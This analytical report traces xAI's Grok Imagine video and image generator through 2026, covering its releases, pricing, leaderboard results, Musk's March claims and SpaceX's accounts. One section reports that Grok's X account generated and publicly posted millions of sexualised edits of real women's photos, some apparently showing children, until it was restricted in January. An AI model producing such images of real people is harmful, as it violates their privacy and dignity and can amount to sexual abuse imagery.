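# Grok Imagine in 2026: Elon Musk's March promises, what was released, and the November team cuts

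## Grok Imagine before March 2026

Grok Imagine turns a typed description or a supplied picture into a still image or a video clip of a few seconds with sound. xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk and a group of co-founders launched in 2023, released it in August 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. In March Musk said the company was "doubling down" on Grok Imagine, and in November SpaceX laid off about 60 of its developers.

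xAI's best-known product is Grok, a name that covers both a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. People reach the chatbot through its own website and phone app, or inside X, the social network that used to be Twitter. xAI bought X in March 2025, so one company owned both the chatbot and the network by the time Imagine appeared. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company estimated that X and Grok together had about 520 million monthly users at the end of 2025, of whom about 89 million used Grok's AI features.

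Grok's website had only 3.4% of chatbot traffic, against 64.5% for ChatGPT and 21.5% for Google's Gemini, according to January 2026 figures from the analytics firm Similarweb cited in Reuters' *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026). Much of Imagine's advantage therefore came from X, where users could make a clip and post it to a very large audience without leaving the site.

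### From the first preview to version 1.0

In December 2024 xAI gave Grok an image model code-named Aurora. According to ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, ‘Spicy’ Mode* (2025), xAI retired Aurora in May 2025 after a string of offensive posts, and Imagine took its place. On 28 July 2025 Musk posted a six-second sample of the new video generator and said xAI was still "working out the bugs". Social Media Today (2025) reported that there was a waitlist in the Grok app and that Musk claimed AI clips would in effect bring back Vine, a defunct app for six-second videos.

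The release followed on 4 August. TechRadar's *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode* describes a tool for SuperGrok and Premium+ subscribers, who paid $30 or $35 a month, that made clips of about six seconds. The "spicy" mode produced adult content and drew complaints at once. On 14 August a coalition of consumer groups asked officials to investigate possible breaches of the laws on non-consensual intimate imagery and children's privacy, in Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025). Jess Weatherbed, a reporter at The Verge, got topless videos of Taylor Swift on first use without asking for nudity. The anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN cited the episode in *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*.

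xAI released version 0.9 on 7 October 2025 and offered it free on all its products. According to Startup Recipe (2025), a Korean technology site, the first version added ambient noise and background music to its clips, and version 0.9 could also match a voice to a character's lip movements and make the character sing.

xAI opened a paid API on 28 January 2026, according to Vercel's *Grok Imagine Image*, letting outside developers use the model from their own software. The API could generate video from a written description alone (text-to-video) or from a still picture and a description (image-to-video), and it could edit existing video by written instruction. Clips take too long to make for an instant reply, so the developer's program sends a request, receives an identification number and uses it to collect the finished file later (TestingCatalog, 2026). Version 1.0 followed on 2 February,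 with better sound and clips of up to ten seconds at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels).

### What xAI has disclosed about the design

Very little is public about the technology behind Grok Imagine. According to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, xAI disclosed nothing about the technology in version 1.0 or how the company built it. SpaceX mentioned only "proprietary models" in its prospectus.

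In August 2025, Grok Imagine's video tool needed a still image to start from, so a user with only a text prompt first had Grok make a picture and then had the tool animate it. By January 2026, the API could generate video from text alone. In October 2025, xAI advertised "native audio + video generation" with no editing required, meaning that the user gets a finished clip with sound. xAI has not said whether a single network produces both the audio and the video or one network passes its work to another.

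The closest thing to a technical description is xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), which describes Aurora as an "autoregressive mixture-of-experts network" trained on billions of examples from the internet to predict the next token in a mixed sequence of text and image data. A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word or part of a picture. An autoregressive model builds an image roughly as a chatbot builds a sentence, predicting each token from the prompt and the tokens before it until the image is complete. In a mixture of experts, only some of the network's sub-networks process any given token, which reduces the computation needed. Aurora also accepted images as part of the prompt, so it could edit a user's photographs. This description covers only still images, and xAI has not disclosed whether Imagine's video model uses the same method.

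### Version 1.0 in numbers

Grok Imagine's clearest advantage was its price. xAI charged $4.20 per minute of finished video, or 70 cents for ten seconds, through its API, which allowed clips of up to 15 seconds. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* includes the following comparison, with generation times from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

| Model | Price per minute of video | Average time to generate a clip |
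|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | $4.20, with audio | 110.1 seconds |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | $4.20, without audio | 89.2 seconds |
| Google Veo 3.1 Preview | $12, with audio | not given |
| OpenAI Sora 2 Pro | $30, with audio | 448.4 seconds |

The times are only a rough guide, because the article does not give the clips' length. Another model, Vidu Q2, was faster than Imagine, averaging 39.1 seconds. xAI justified the combination by saying that making a usable video takes many attempts, and that its early partners had no use for high quality if each attempt was slow and expensive.

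All the usage figures come from xAI itself. In its launch post, which TechSpot (2026) reproduced, xAI said Grok Imagine had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days, or about 41 million a day. At a staff meeting on 11 February, executives said it was generating about 50 million videos a day and had generated more than 6 billion images in 30 days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils xAI Overhaul, Lunar AI Ambitions*. The launch post gave no user or revenue figures, and xAI had made the generator free with version 0.9, so the number of videos is weak evidence of commercial success.

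### How a preference leaderboard works

The claim that Imagine was among the best video generators rested mainly on preference leaderboards. On these sites, people see clips from two models without knowing which model made which, and pick the one they prefer. The operator computes each model's score from many of these choices, and a win over a highly rated model counts for more than a win over a low-rated one.

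At launch, version 1.0 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's text-to-video and image-to-video leaderboards, ahead of Runway Gen-4.5, Kling 2.5 Turbo and Veo 3.1. (DeepLearning.AI discloses in its article that its founder, Andrew Ng, has a personal investment in Artificial Analysis.) On LM Arena, a rival leaderboard, version 1.0 ranked first in image-to-video with 1,400 points to Veo 3.1's 1,395, but fourth in text-to-video with 1,362, behind models including Veo 3.1 (1,371) and Sora 2 Pro (1,369).

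Those gaps are tiny. LM Arena reports its scores as Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that people prefer model A to model B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), where A and B are the two scores. Viewers would therefore choose a model with a 5-point lead about 50.7% of the time, and if a model trailed by 9 points, they would choose its rival about 51.3% of the time. So LM Arena's "first" and "fourth" places describe models that most viewers could hardly have ranked. The scores do support the conclusion that Imagine had caught up with Google and OpenAI on short clips six months after its first release. Imagine won by wider margins in video-editing tests that xAI published, but xAI chose the tests and the opponents. Raters preferred Imagine to Runway Aleph 64.1% of the time and to Kling O1 57% of the time.

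A vote records which of two short clips someone preferred. It doesn't measure how many attempts a user needed, what the clip cost, how many people use the model, or whether a character's face stays the same from one clip to the next, which matters to anyone assembling a longer film. Early users of version 1.0 joined clips into short films. TechSpot described a 50-second one by xAI's creative ambassador about an android that plays the cello. But TechSpot also noted poor lip synchronisation in xAI's demonstration clips, and Oliver Campbell, of the games company Capcom, found that a scene mixing a cartoon character with realistic footage degraded as it ran and got "very messy at 10 seconds".

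### The sexualised images of December and January

While xAI was preparing version 1.0, Grok's image tools set off investigations on several continents. On 29 December 2025, according to Newswav, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok's X account with requests to undress women and children in photographs, and the account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from that account between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

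The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December. It used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 images in the sample (65%) were sexualised and 101 (0.5%) appeared to show children. Scaling those shares up to the full total gave estimates of 3,002,712 and 23,338.

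Sampling error has little effect on the first number. The second is based on 101 cases, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction, to between 19,000 and 28,000. The Center's definition of a sexualized image matters more than sampling error, because it covered photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, underwear or swimwear. The Center also did not look at the prompts. The estimate of three million is therefore not a count of victims, since it mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok invented from text, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out.

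Two other studies used different methods. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through one AI model that identified women and another that judged whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They made a deliberately cautious estimate of 41%, or 1.8 million sexual images of women. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), the research group AI Forensics reported that 53% of the more than 20,000 images it analysed, most of them from the last week of December, showed people in "minimal attire". Given how much the definitions differ, results between 41% and 65% agree fairly well, and the scale of the problem is not in serious doubt. Musk said at the time that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. The Center's figure does not strictly contradict that, since its definition includes children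 in swimwear, but Musk was answering a narrower charge than the researchers had made.

xAI and X tightened the rules in two steps. On 8 January (9 January in some accounts) they limited image generation on X to paying users, which cut the volume sharply. On 14 January X stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying and non-paying users alike. It also announced a block on generating such images of real people in places where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, another DeepLearning.AI article. On X this worked to a large extent. In AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) the group put the share of images with minimal attire at below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The new rules did not reach Grok's own website and app, where the group could still get far more explicit images than on X.

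If the executives' figure of 6 billion images in 30 days is right, Grok was producing about 200 million images a day by early February, while its public account had posted about half a million a day at the height of the scandal. All three estimates cover only the small public part of the output, and they leave out video.

By early January, France, Britain, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were investigating, according to TechSpot (2026). The European Commission opened an inquiry into X soon afterwards, and French authorities raided X's offices in the first week of February. Canada and California also had inquiries that were still open in April, by which time they had become a problem for SpaceX, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

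### SpaceX buys xAI

SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026, the same day that xAI launched Grok Imagine 1.0. The deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, including $250 billion for xAI, according to unnamed people in Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX was preparing to go public later that year, partly to pay for Musk's plan to put data centres in orbit. xAI became SpaceX's AI group but kept using its old name for a while.

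xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba resigned on 9 and 10 February, leaving six of the original twelve. On 11 February, Musk announced a reorganisation at a staff meeting that he made public on X, and he confirmed layoffs the same day. The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs* named Hang Gao, who had worked on Imagine's video generation, among the engineers who had left. Musk told the meeting that xAI still had more than 1,000 employees and was hiring.

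Imagine was one of four divisions in the new structure, as Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) also reported. Aman Madaan took charge of the Grok chatbot and voice products, Manuel Kroiss of the coding models, and Toby Pohlen of Macrohard, a project to automate the work of whole companies with AI agents. Guodong Zhang, one of the remaining co-founders, headed Imagine. The structure formally gave video the same standing as the chatbot, but Reuters reported that executives at the same meeting called coding a priority, and Musk predicted that Grok's coding model would be "state of the art" within two to three months. Zhang ran Imagine for about a month before announcing his departure on 12 March, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

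## What Musk promised in March 2026

On 12 March, the day Imagine's head, Guodong Zhang, announced his departure, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". He was referring to the whole company, not just Imagine. Bloomberg reported that Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang, also left Imagine that week.

By 16 March, nine of the eleven people who had co-founded xAI with Musk had left, along with about a dozen senior engineers, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The last two reportedly left before the end of the month, according to *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (The Next Web, 2026). Three of the four division heads Musk had named in February lasted less than two months, including Manuel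 Kroiss, who was one of those last two co-founders, and Toby Pohlen, who had left Macrohard earlier.

Musk was also hiring, mostly to fix a product other than Grok Imagine. SpaceX's AI group, which still called itself xAI, hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. They were among nearly a dozen recruits in a few weeks, according to Particle.news' *xAI’s Last Original Cofounder Leaves as Musk Rebuilds Under SpaceX*, which described the hiring as a way to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding and products.

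### Did the company also cut Imagine staff in March?

Several outlets wrote in late March that the company had laid off part of the Imagine team. They were mostly repeating Business Insider. Claw Times, for example, credits Business Insider with reporting that the company cut parts of the Imagine and Macrohard teams. AllMind's *The xAI exodus*, a summary of the mid-March coverage, lists Imagine among the stalled projects.

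The dates are much less clear. Longport's *All "Co-Founders" Resign, Musk "Completely Restructures" xAI* reported layoffs on both teams and the loss of dozens of employees "over the past few months". That period includes the February reorganisation, when Musk confirmed layoffs and at least one Imagine engineer left. The company therefore probably cut some Imagine staff in early 2026, but these accounts don't establish that it did so in March, and none gives a number for Imagine alone. Only Zhang's and Liu's departures from Imagine have a firm March date.

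### The minute-long stories

Musk's posts that month did not suggest that the project had stalled. On 7 March he wrote that Imagine was getting better "almost every day", according to *Grok Imagine Is Improving Daily* (2026) by BASENOR, a Tesla accessories seller whose news blog reproduces many of his posts. On 16 March he posted "Grok Imagine triple gold" with three medal symbols, according to BASENOR's *Grok Hits 'Triple Gold'* (2026).

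On 19 March Musk shared three videos within 12 minutes and described one as a "Minute-long story made w Grok Imagine". BASENOR's *Grok 'Imagine' Can Now Generate Minute-Long AI Stories* (2026) took this to mean the tool could now produce a full minute of video from a prompt. Musk's wording doesn't support that, because a story "made with" Imagine can be a set of short clips joined afterwards, and users had been making films that way since version 1.0. When version 1.0 launched, the API limited clips to 15 seconds, so a minute would have taken at least four. A week after Musk's posts, Business Today's *As OpenAI exits Sora, Elon Musk turns spotlight on Grok Imagine* (2026) still listed ten-second videos among the tool's features.

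The difference matters when judging the technology because a model that generates a whole minute has to keep faces, rooms and the plot consistent by itself. When a person joins six clips, they do much of this work by choosing the best attempts. The videos showed that a patient user could make a watchable minute with Imagine, but not how many attempts it took.

On 23 March Musk wrote that Imagine "gets better every week" and urged people to update the app. He named no new feature.

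### OpenAI closes Sora

The next day OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator. It had previewed Sora in February 2024 and released an app for making and sharing clips in September 2025. OpenAI shut down the app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the last day of the API, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026).

The decision looked sudden from outside. TechInformed (2026) noted that OpenAI had added longer clips and higher resolution to the API on 12 March and an editor to the app on 19 March. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI under a deal to put its characters in Sora, but it learned of the closure about an hour before the public, according to Kotaku.

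Most of what is known about the reasons comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation. Sora peaked at about a million users and then fell to about half that, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, and OpenAI moved its limited computing power to coding tools, business products and agents. The Journal attributes the best-known figure, a loss of roughly $1 million a day, to only one "person familiar with the matter", in a sentence quoted by Kotaku. If the figure is right and applies to the later months, OpenAI was losing about $2 a day on each daily user.

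The cost of the next model also counted against Sora. The team had proposed training one to make videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI decided it was too expensive to train, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. By then Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on Artificial Analysis's text-to-video leaderboard, behind models from xAI, Google, Kling and ByteDance. OpenAI could have kept the old model running, but making Sora competitive again would have required heavy spending.

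### "We are doubling down"

Musk answered on 25 March, "The next @Grok Imagine release will be epic." He added, "We are doubling down." Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI 'Doubling Down' on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026) presented this as a plan to upgrade the generator and take advantage of the opening OpenAI had left.

Musk did not say whether doubling down on Imagine meant giving it more money, staff or chips. He posted less than two weeks after Imagine's leader had left, and the best-known recruits that month came from a coding company. He could still have been moving chips to Imagine without telling anyone, but he gave no starting figure, so nobody outside the company could later work out whether he had committed more.

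At about the same time, he posted a more useful statement, "Big release next week." Kanchwala (2026), in *Elon Musk Teases 'Big' Update For Grok Imagine*, expected the update to follow instructions more closely and produce better images. If weeks start on Monday, Musk's deadline was Sunday 5 April. One X user gave a looser date, writing on 27 March that a major upgrade would come in the first half of April.

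### The argument from light

On 30 March, Musk replied to someone who had asked why he was continuing with AI video while others gave up. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reacts To OpenAI Shutting Down Sora* (2026) reproduces the post. "The future of AI is primarily video understanding and generation," Musk wrote, because photons (particles of light) are "by far the highest bandwidth form of communication". He called video tools essential for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task.

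A rough calculation supports Musk on bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second. One uncompressed 720p frame has 921,600 pixels at 24 bits each, so 24 frames a second come to about 531 million bits per second. Someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about 200 bits of text per second. A streaming service can compress 720p video to around 5 million bits per second, which is still some 25,000 times as much data as reading.

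The step from bandwidth to AGI needs more support than Musk gave it. The best available support is that video can teach a model things that text usually leaves out. Writers seldom record how a cup tips or how cloth folds, because every reader already knows. To predict the next frame of a video well, a model has to learn something about how objects move and what happens when they collide, and a robot needs that kind of knowledge. AI researchers call a system that can predict its surroundings in this way a world model. OpenAI evidently saw value in the idea even as it closed Sora. Axios's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the Sora researchers would continue "world simulation research to advance robotics". xAI had made a similar bet and hired two Nvidia researchers, Zeeshan Patel and Ethan He, to build world models for games and robots, according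 to Sacra's *xAI*.

One weakness is that the amount of data is a poor measure of what a model can learn from it. Compression can remove about 99% of the raw bits in video because neighbouring pixels and successive frames are nearly the same, and much of what remains is detail such as the texture of a wall. A model can learn more about falling objects from a page of a physics textbook, which contains very little data, than from hours of footage. Photons also give video no special advantage, since they carry text through optical fibre just as quickly.

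Even if Musk is right that AGI requires models that understand and generate video, that is a reason to pay for research on such models. It doesn't by itself justify running a service that makes tens of millions of short clips a day for the public. OpenAI accepted much of the premise and still closed its product. To justify the service on these grounds, Musk would have had to show that Imagine pays for the research, or that its models or its users' choices improve the world models. In the post, he said something about money but didn't argue that Imagine improves the world models.

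### What "positive gross margin" means

In the same reply, Musk wrote that Imagine was "positive gross margin" for xAI and "not a money loser". A product can have a positive gross margin and still lose money, because gross margin counts only the direct costs of providing a service. It is revenue minus those costs, as a share of revenue. For a video generator, direct costs include electricity, data-centre space, payment fees and wear on the chips that make customers' clips, but not research and development or training the model.

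On 30 March, the day of Musk's post, SpaceX confidentially submitted its first draft prospectus to the US securities regulator, according to the cover of its *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1, Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) later gave investors the results for January to March. These results cover the company's whole AI segment, which includes X as well as Grok.

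| AI segment, January to March 2026 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 818 |
| Cost of revenue (direct costs) | 456 |
| Research and development | 2,379 |
| Selling, general and administrative costs | 463 |
| Operating loss, after an $11 million restructuring credit | 2,469 |

Revenue exceeded direct costs by $362 million, a gross margin of 44%, but the segment lost about $3 for every dollar of revenue. Musk's statement about Imagine could therefore be true even if the product loses a lot of money after training costs and salaries.

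Imagine's margin also depends heavily on which chips SpaceX treats as a direct cost. SpaceX's cost of revenue was only $5 million higher than in the same quarter of 2025, before Imagine existed, although Imagine was now producing more than 40 million videos a day. Perhaps the videos were cheap to make, or savings elsewhere hid their cost. SpaceX may also have booked part of the cost under research and development, where depreciation of GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, rose by $908 million. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right, and the answer could determine whether Imagine's margin is positive or negative.

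Gross margin also excludes opportunity cost, which is what the chips would have earned in their best other use, such as renting them to another AI company. SpaceX began doing that in May.

### How much subscription income belongs to Imagine?

The revenue side is just as uncertain, because most people who pay for Imagine don't pay for it separately. They buy a SuperGrok or X Premium subscription that also includes the chatbot and other features. Someone at the company has to decide how much of each subscription to credit to Imagine. If A is Imagine's API income, S is total subscription income, s is the share of S credited to Imagine, and C is Imagine's direct cost, then:

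gross margin = (A + sS − C) / (A + sS)

When C is larger than A, the margin is positive only if s is greater than (C − A) / S. For example, if a subscriber pays $30 a month, their clips cost the company $6 to make (an invented figure), and API income is ignored, the break-even share is 20%. If the company credits half the fee to Imagine, the product brings in $15 and has a gross margin of 60%. If it credits one tenth, the product brings in $3 and loses $3 after costs, even though the subscriber's behaviour and the cost of the clips are the same. If the company also counts clips made for people who pay nothing, C rises and so does the break-even share.

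API sales would avoid this problem because customers pay for each second of video, but those sales seem to have been small. SpaceX reported that income from "AI solutions and infrastructure", the category that includes the API, rose by $191 million from the first quarter of 2025. It attributed $177 million of the rise to subscriptions and $12 million to data licensing, which leaves about $2 million for everything else. At $4.20 a minute, $2 million buys about 4.8 million six-second clips, or roughly three hours of Imagine's output at the rate xAI had announced. This is only an inference, since a fall in API income from Grok's text models could have hidden a larger gain from video.

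The number of people paying for a SuperGrok plan rose from about 900,000 at the end of December to 1.9 million at the end of March, though the later count included a new SuperGrok Lite plan. Imagine may have contributed to the growth, since xAI had limited image generation on X to paying users in January, but how much is unknown outside the company. The Substack newsletter theinnovationattorney pointed out that the prospectus has no separate figures for Grok subscriptions or API revenue.

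It is tempting to estimate Imagine's income from its list price instead. xAI said that Imagine had made 1.245 billion videos in the 30 days before version 1.0 came out. If each lasted six seconds, that is 124.5 million minutes, worth about $523 million at the API price. But xAI's revenue for the whole third quarter of 2025 was $107 million, according to internal documents that Bloomberg obtained and Sacra cites. (Sacra treats that figure as including X, which can't be right, because SpaceX's AI segment, with X in it, averaged about $800 million a quarter in 2025.)

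The two periods are several months apart, and xAI was growing, so the first quarter of 2026 is a fairer test. Three months of clips at the same rate would have cost $1.57 billion at list price, nearly twice the revenue of the entire AI segment, which includes advertising on X. xAI must have earned far less than 42 cents each on most of the clips, and it earned nothing directly on many. The list price is what a developer would have paid for a clip, so it is a poor guide to what the company received from ordinary users.

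Musk's comparison with Sora has the same flaw. Sora's income also came mostly from subscriptions to a larger product, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, so its loss depends on how much of that income is credited to Sora. It is also not public which costs the Journal's source included in the $1 million a day. If those costs included research or training, Musk was comparing a figure for Sora that counted them with one for Imagine that didn't. Imagine's lower price and shorter generation times suggest that it may well have been cheaper to run, but the two statements can't establish by how much.

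### Which statements could be checked

"Big release next week" was the only thing Musk wrote about Imagine in March that had a deadline. He didn't define "big", so almost any update by 5 April could have met it. His gross margin claim can be checked, but only by SpaceX, which has the figures and the rule for dividing subscription income.

| Date in March | Musk's statement | Date or measurable result |
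|---|---|---|
| 7 and 23 | Imagine gets better "almost every day", then "every week" | None |
| 16 | "Grok Imagine triple gold" | Rankings are measurable, but he named none |
| 19 | "Minute-long story made w Grok Imagine" | The video's length, but not how many clips or attempts went into it |
| 25 | The next release "will be epic" | None |
| 25 | "We are doubling down" | None: no budget, staff or chips |
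| About 25 | "Big release next week" | A release by 5 April |
| 30 | Video tools are "essential" for AGI | None |
| 30 | Imagine has a "positive gross margin" | Measurable, but only with SpaceX's internal accounts |

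## What was released between April and October 2026

Two days before Musk's deadline for a "big release", SpaceX's AI group added a new image model to Grok Imagine. The group still published its product news as xAI, and on Friday 3 April xAI (2026) announced "Quality mode" on X, promising finer detail, better lettering inside pictures and more creative control. In a second post, xAI told users to select the mode in the prompt bar and said the previous model would stay available as Speed.

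Musk therefore met his deadline, but with a model for still pictures. He had made the promise in the week that OpenAI closed a video product, yet Quality mode helped video only indirectly, by giving users a better picture to animate. Some followers had expected more. BASENOR's *xAI Imagine 2.0* (2026) had reported that "major upgrades" were due within weeks, then described Quality mode as something the company shipped "rather than waiting for a full 'Imagine 2.0' rollout". An image model numbered 2.0 arrived four months later.

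On 30 April the group began testing Imagine Agent on the web, using software that breaks a broad request into steps and carries them out. A user could ask for a one-minute film or a complete set of manga pages, and the agent produced the images and clips on an open canvas, according to TestingCatalog's *xAI debuts Imagine Agent in Grok with open Canvas AI workspace* (2026). Users had previously planned these steps themselves, one prompt at a time. Each clip was still limited to 15 seconds.

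xAI released the new image model to outside developers on 6 May (*Grok Imagine Quality Mode API*, 2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud service, listed the model at 5 cents for an image about 1,000 pixels wide and 7 cents for one twice as wide, compared with 2 cents for an image from the standard model.

### Video 1.5 in June

Grok Imagine Video 1.5 was the first new video model since February. Developers could try a preview through the API in the first days of June, and Musk confirmed the launch on 4 June, according to BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026). The general release followed on 16 June. xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) describes two versions, the full model for developers and Video 1.5 Fast for the website and phone apps.

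Unlike version 1.0, Video 1.5 could not make a video from a written description alone. It needed a starting picture, so developers who wanted text-to-video had to make a still first or use the older model, which remained on sale. *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*, a page for developers who use the model through Cloudflare, lists a clip length of 1 to 15 seconds and a resolution of 480p or 720p. Version 1.0 had the same maximums in the API.

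The clearest improvement was speed. According to xAI, Video 1.5 Fast made a six-second 720p clip in about 25 seconds, while the previous model took more than 40. xAI called this almost double the speed. The new model was 1.6 times as fast if the old time was 40 seconds, and twice as fast if it was 50. Making ten of these clips for a minute of film, with one attempt at each, now took a little over four minutes in total instead of more than six and a half.

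The company reported those times for the Fast version in the app. They can't be compared with the 110 seconds that Artificial Analysis measured for version 1.0, because that test used clips of unknown length. Developers using the full model had no such promise. In November, xAI still told API customers in its *Video Generation* guide that a request "typically takes up to several minutes".

Sound was the other main selling point. Version 1.0 already made clips with sound, but TechSpot had noticed poor lip synchronisation in its demonstrations. xAI wrote that Video 1.5 generates sound effects, background noise and dialogue "in the same pass" as the picture, so that each sound matches the action that causes it. It also said that speech was clearer and better matched to the lips. The "same pass" description is the closest xAI has come to explaining how Imagine combines sound and video. It suggests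 that the model produces the two together instead of adding a soundtrack to a finished clip, although xAI has still not described the network.

xAI also claimed better movement, with fewer distortions and more believable weight and momentum. It published no measurements for this, but a preference leaderboard gives some idea of the overall gain. The preview entered Artificial Analysis's image-to-video ranking in first place with 1,404 points, 52 more than its predecessor, according to BASENOR. On the Elo scale, a 52-point lead means that viewers would choose the newer model's clip about 57% of the time. In the other 43 of 100 blind comparisons, they would still have picked the clip from the older model. That is a real improvement and enough to take first place, but a casual user could easily have missed it.

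### The price doubled

Video 1.5 cost much more than the model it replaced. The Context's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Shows the Real Pricing Shape of API Video* (2026) lists the new model's June prices. *Grok Imagine Video vs Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*, from AI/ML API, a reseller of access to AI models, lists the older model's prices. The 1080p price comes from *grok-imagine-video-1.5*, the model's page in xAI's developer documentation.

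| Resolution | Older model, per second | Video 1.5, per second | Video 1.5, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480p | $0.05 | $0.08 | $4.80 |
| 720p | $0.07 | $0.14 | $8.40 |
| 1080p (from 31 July) | not offered | $0.25 | $15.00 |

Developers also paid one cent for each starting picture. The group kept these prices when it dropped "preview" from the model's name in mid-June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of documentation changes.

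In February xAI had defended its low price by pointing out that people make many attempts for every clip they keep. This means that a usable second costs the price per second divided by the share of clips the user keeps. If a film-maker kept one in five clips from the older model at 720p, each usable second cost 35 cents. With Video 1.5, the film-maker would have to keep two in five to pay the same. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the new model was that much more reliable, since a 57% preference for single clips is weak evidence of how often a clip is good enough to use.

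App subscribers didn't pay by the second, so for them the better model was an upgrade. The higher price applied to developers, who had been drawn to Imagine mainly by its low cost.

### References and 1080p at the end of July

On 31 July, the group removed two of the June model's limits. xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026) announced text-to-video and native 1080p, which has 2.25 times as many pixels as 720p. "Native" means that the model generates the detail itself, rather than software enlarging a smaller picture (upscaling).

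Text-to-video returned, but indirectly. According to xAI's *Release Notes* (2026), the system turns the description into a still image and then animates it, without showing the user the still. Imagine worked in much the same way in August 2025, except that users had to make the still themselves. With this design, a better image model can immediately improve the opening frames. However, the image model fixes the composition before anything moves, so a poor first frame can spoil the whole clip.

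The more useful addition for film-makers was probably reference-to-video. If a user describes a character in ten separate prompts, the model is likely to draw ten slightly different people. A starting picture helps, but it also sets the clip's first frame, whereas a reference picture only shows the model what a face, product or room looks like. Users could supply up to seven references at once to keep a character and change the setting, or keep both and change only the action. The older model already accepted reference pictures, as xAI's *Video Overview* documented in May, but Video 1.5 did not support them at its release.

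Voice references did the same for speech but were more restricted. In the app, they were at first available only to US subscribers on two of the more expensive plans. Tech Dev Notes recorded on 1 August that only "trusted partners" in the United States could use them in the API, and that developers had to choose from preset voices. Since May the group had let developers clone a voice from a short recording for its speech products, but it did not let them upload a recording for video. So a film-maker could keep a character's voice constant but could not give the character a particular actor's voice inside Imagine.

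Clips made from references stayed at 720p, so film-makers couldn't combine the new higher resolution with the best tool for keeping a character's face the same.

By 13 November, the date on the developer guide, Video 1.5 accepted up to 14 reference pictures. Users could also supply the exact first and last frames and have the model fill in the movement between them, or place up to four more pictures at chosen moments in the clip. Someone making a longer film could use the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. This makes the 15-second limit less troublesome, though the light, movement or sound can still change abruptly at each join.

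| | Older model | Video 1.5 in June | Video 1.5 by 13 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest new clip | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Highest resolution | 720p | 720p | 1080p, or 720p with references |
| Video from text alone | yes | no | yes, through a hidden still |
| Reference pictures | yes | no | up to 14 |
| Editing or extending existing video | yes | no | no |

The last row doesn't show that anyone who wanted to edit an existing video by written instruction, or continue one from its last frame, still had to use the older, weaker model. In both May and November, that model accepted at most 8.7 seconds of video for editing. It could add up to 10 seconds to a clip of at most 15 seconds, for a maximum of 25 seconds after one extension.

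### Image 2.0 and the quieter autumn

A week after the video update, the group replaced the model behind Quality mode. xAI's *Image 2.0* (2026), published on 7 August, presented the new model as a tool for people who revise a picture several times before using it. The "magic wand" changes only the part of a picture that the user points at. Segmentation selects the exact outline of an object for editing, and background removal cuts out a subject for use elsewhere. Smart resize changes the shape of a picture and fills in the missing areas. The group also added templates for tasks such as product photographs and headshots. These already contained most of the instructions, which helped users who didn't know how to write a good prompt.

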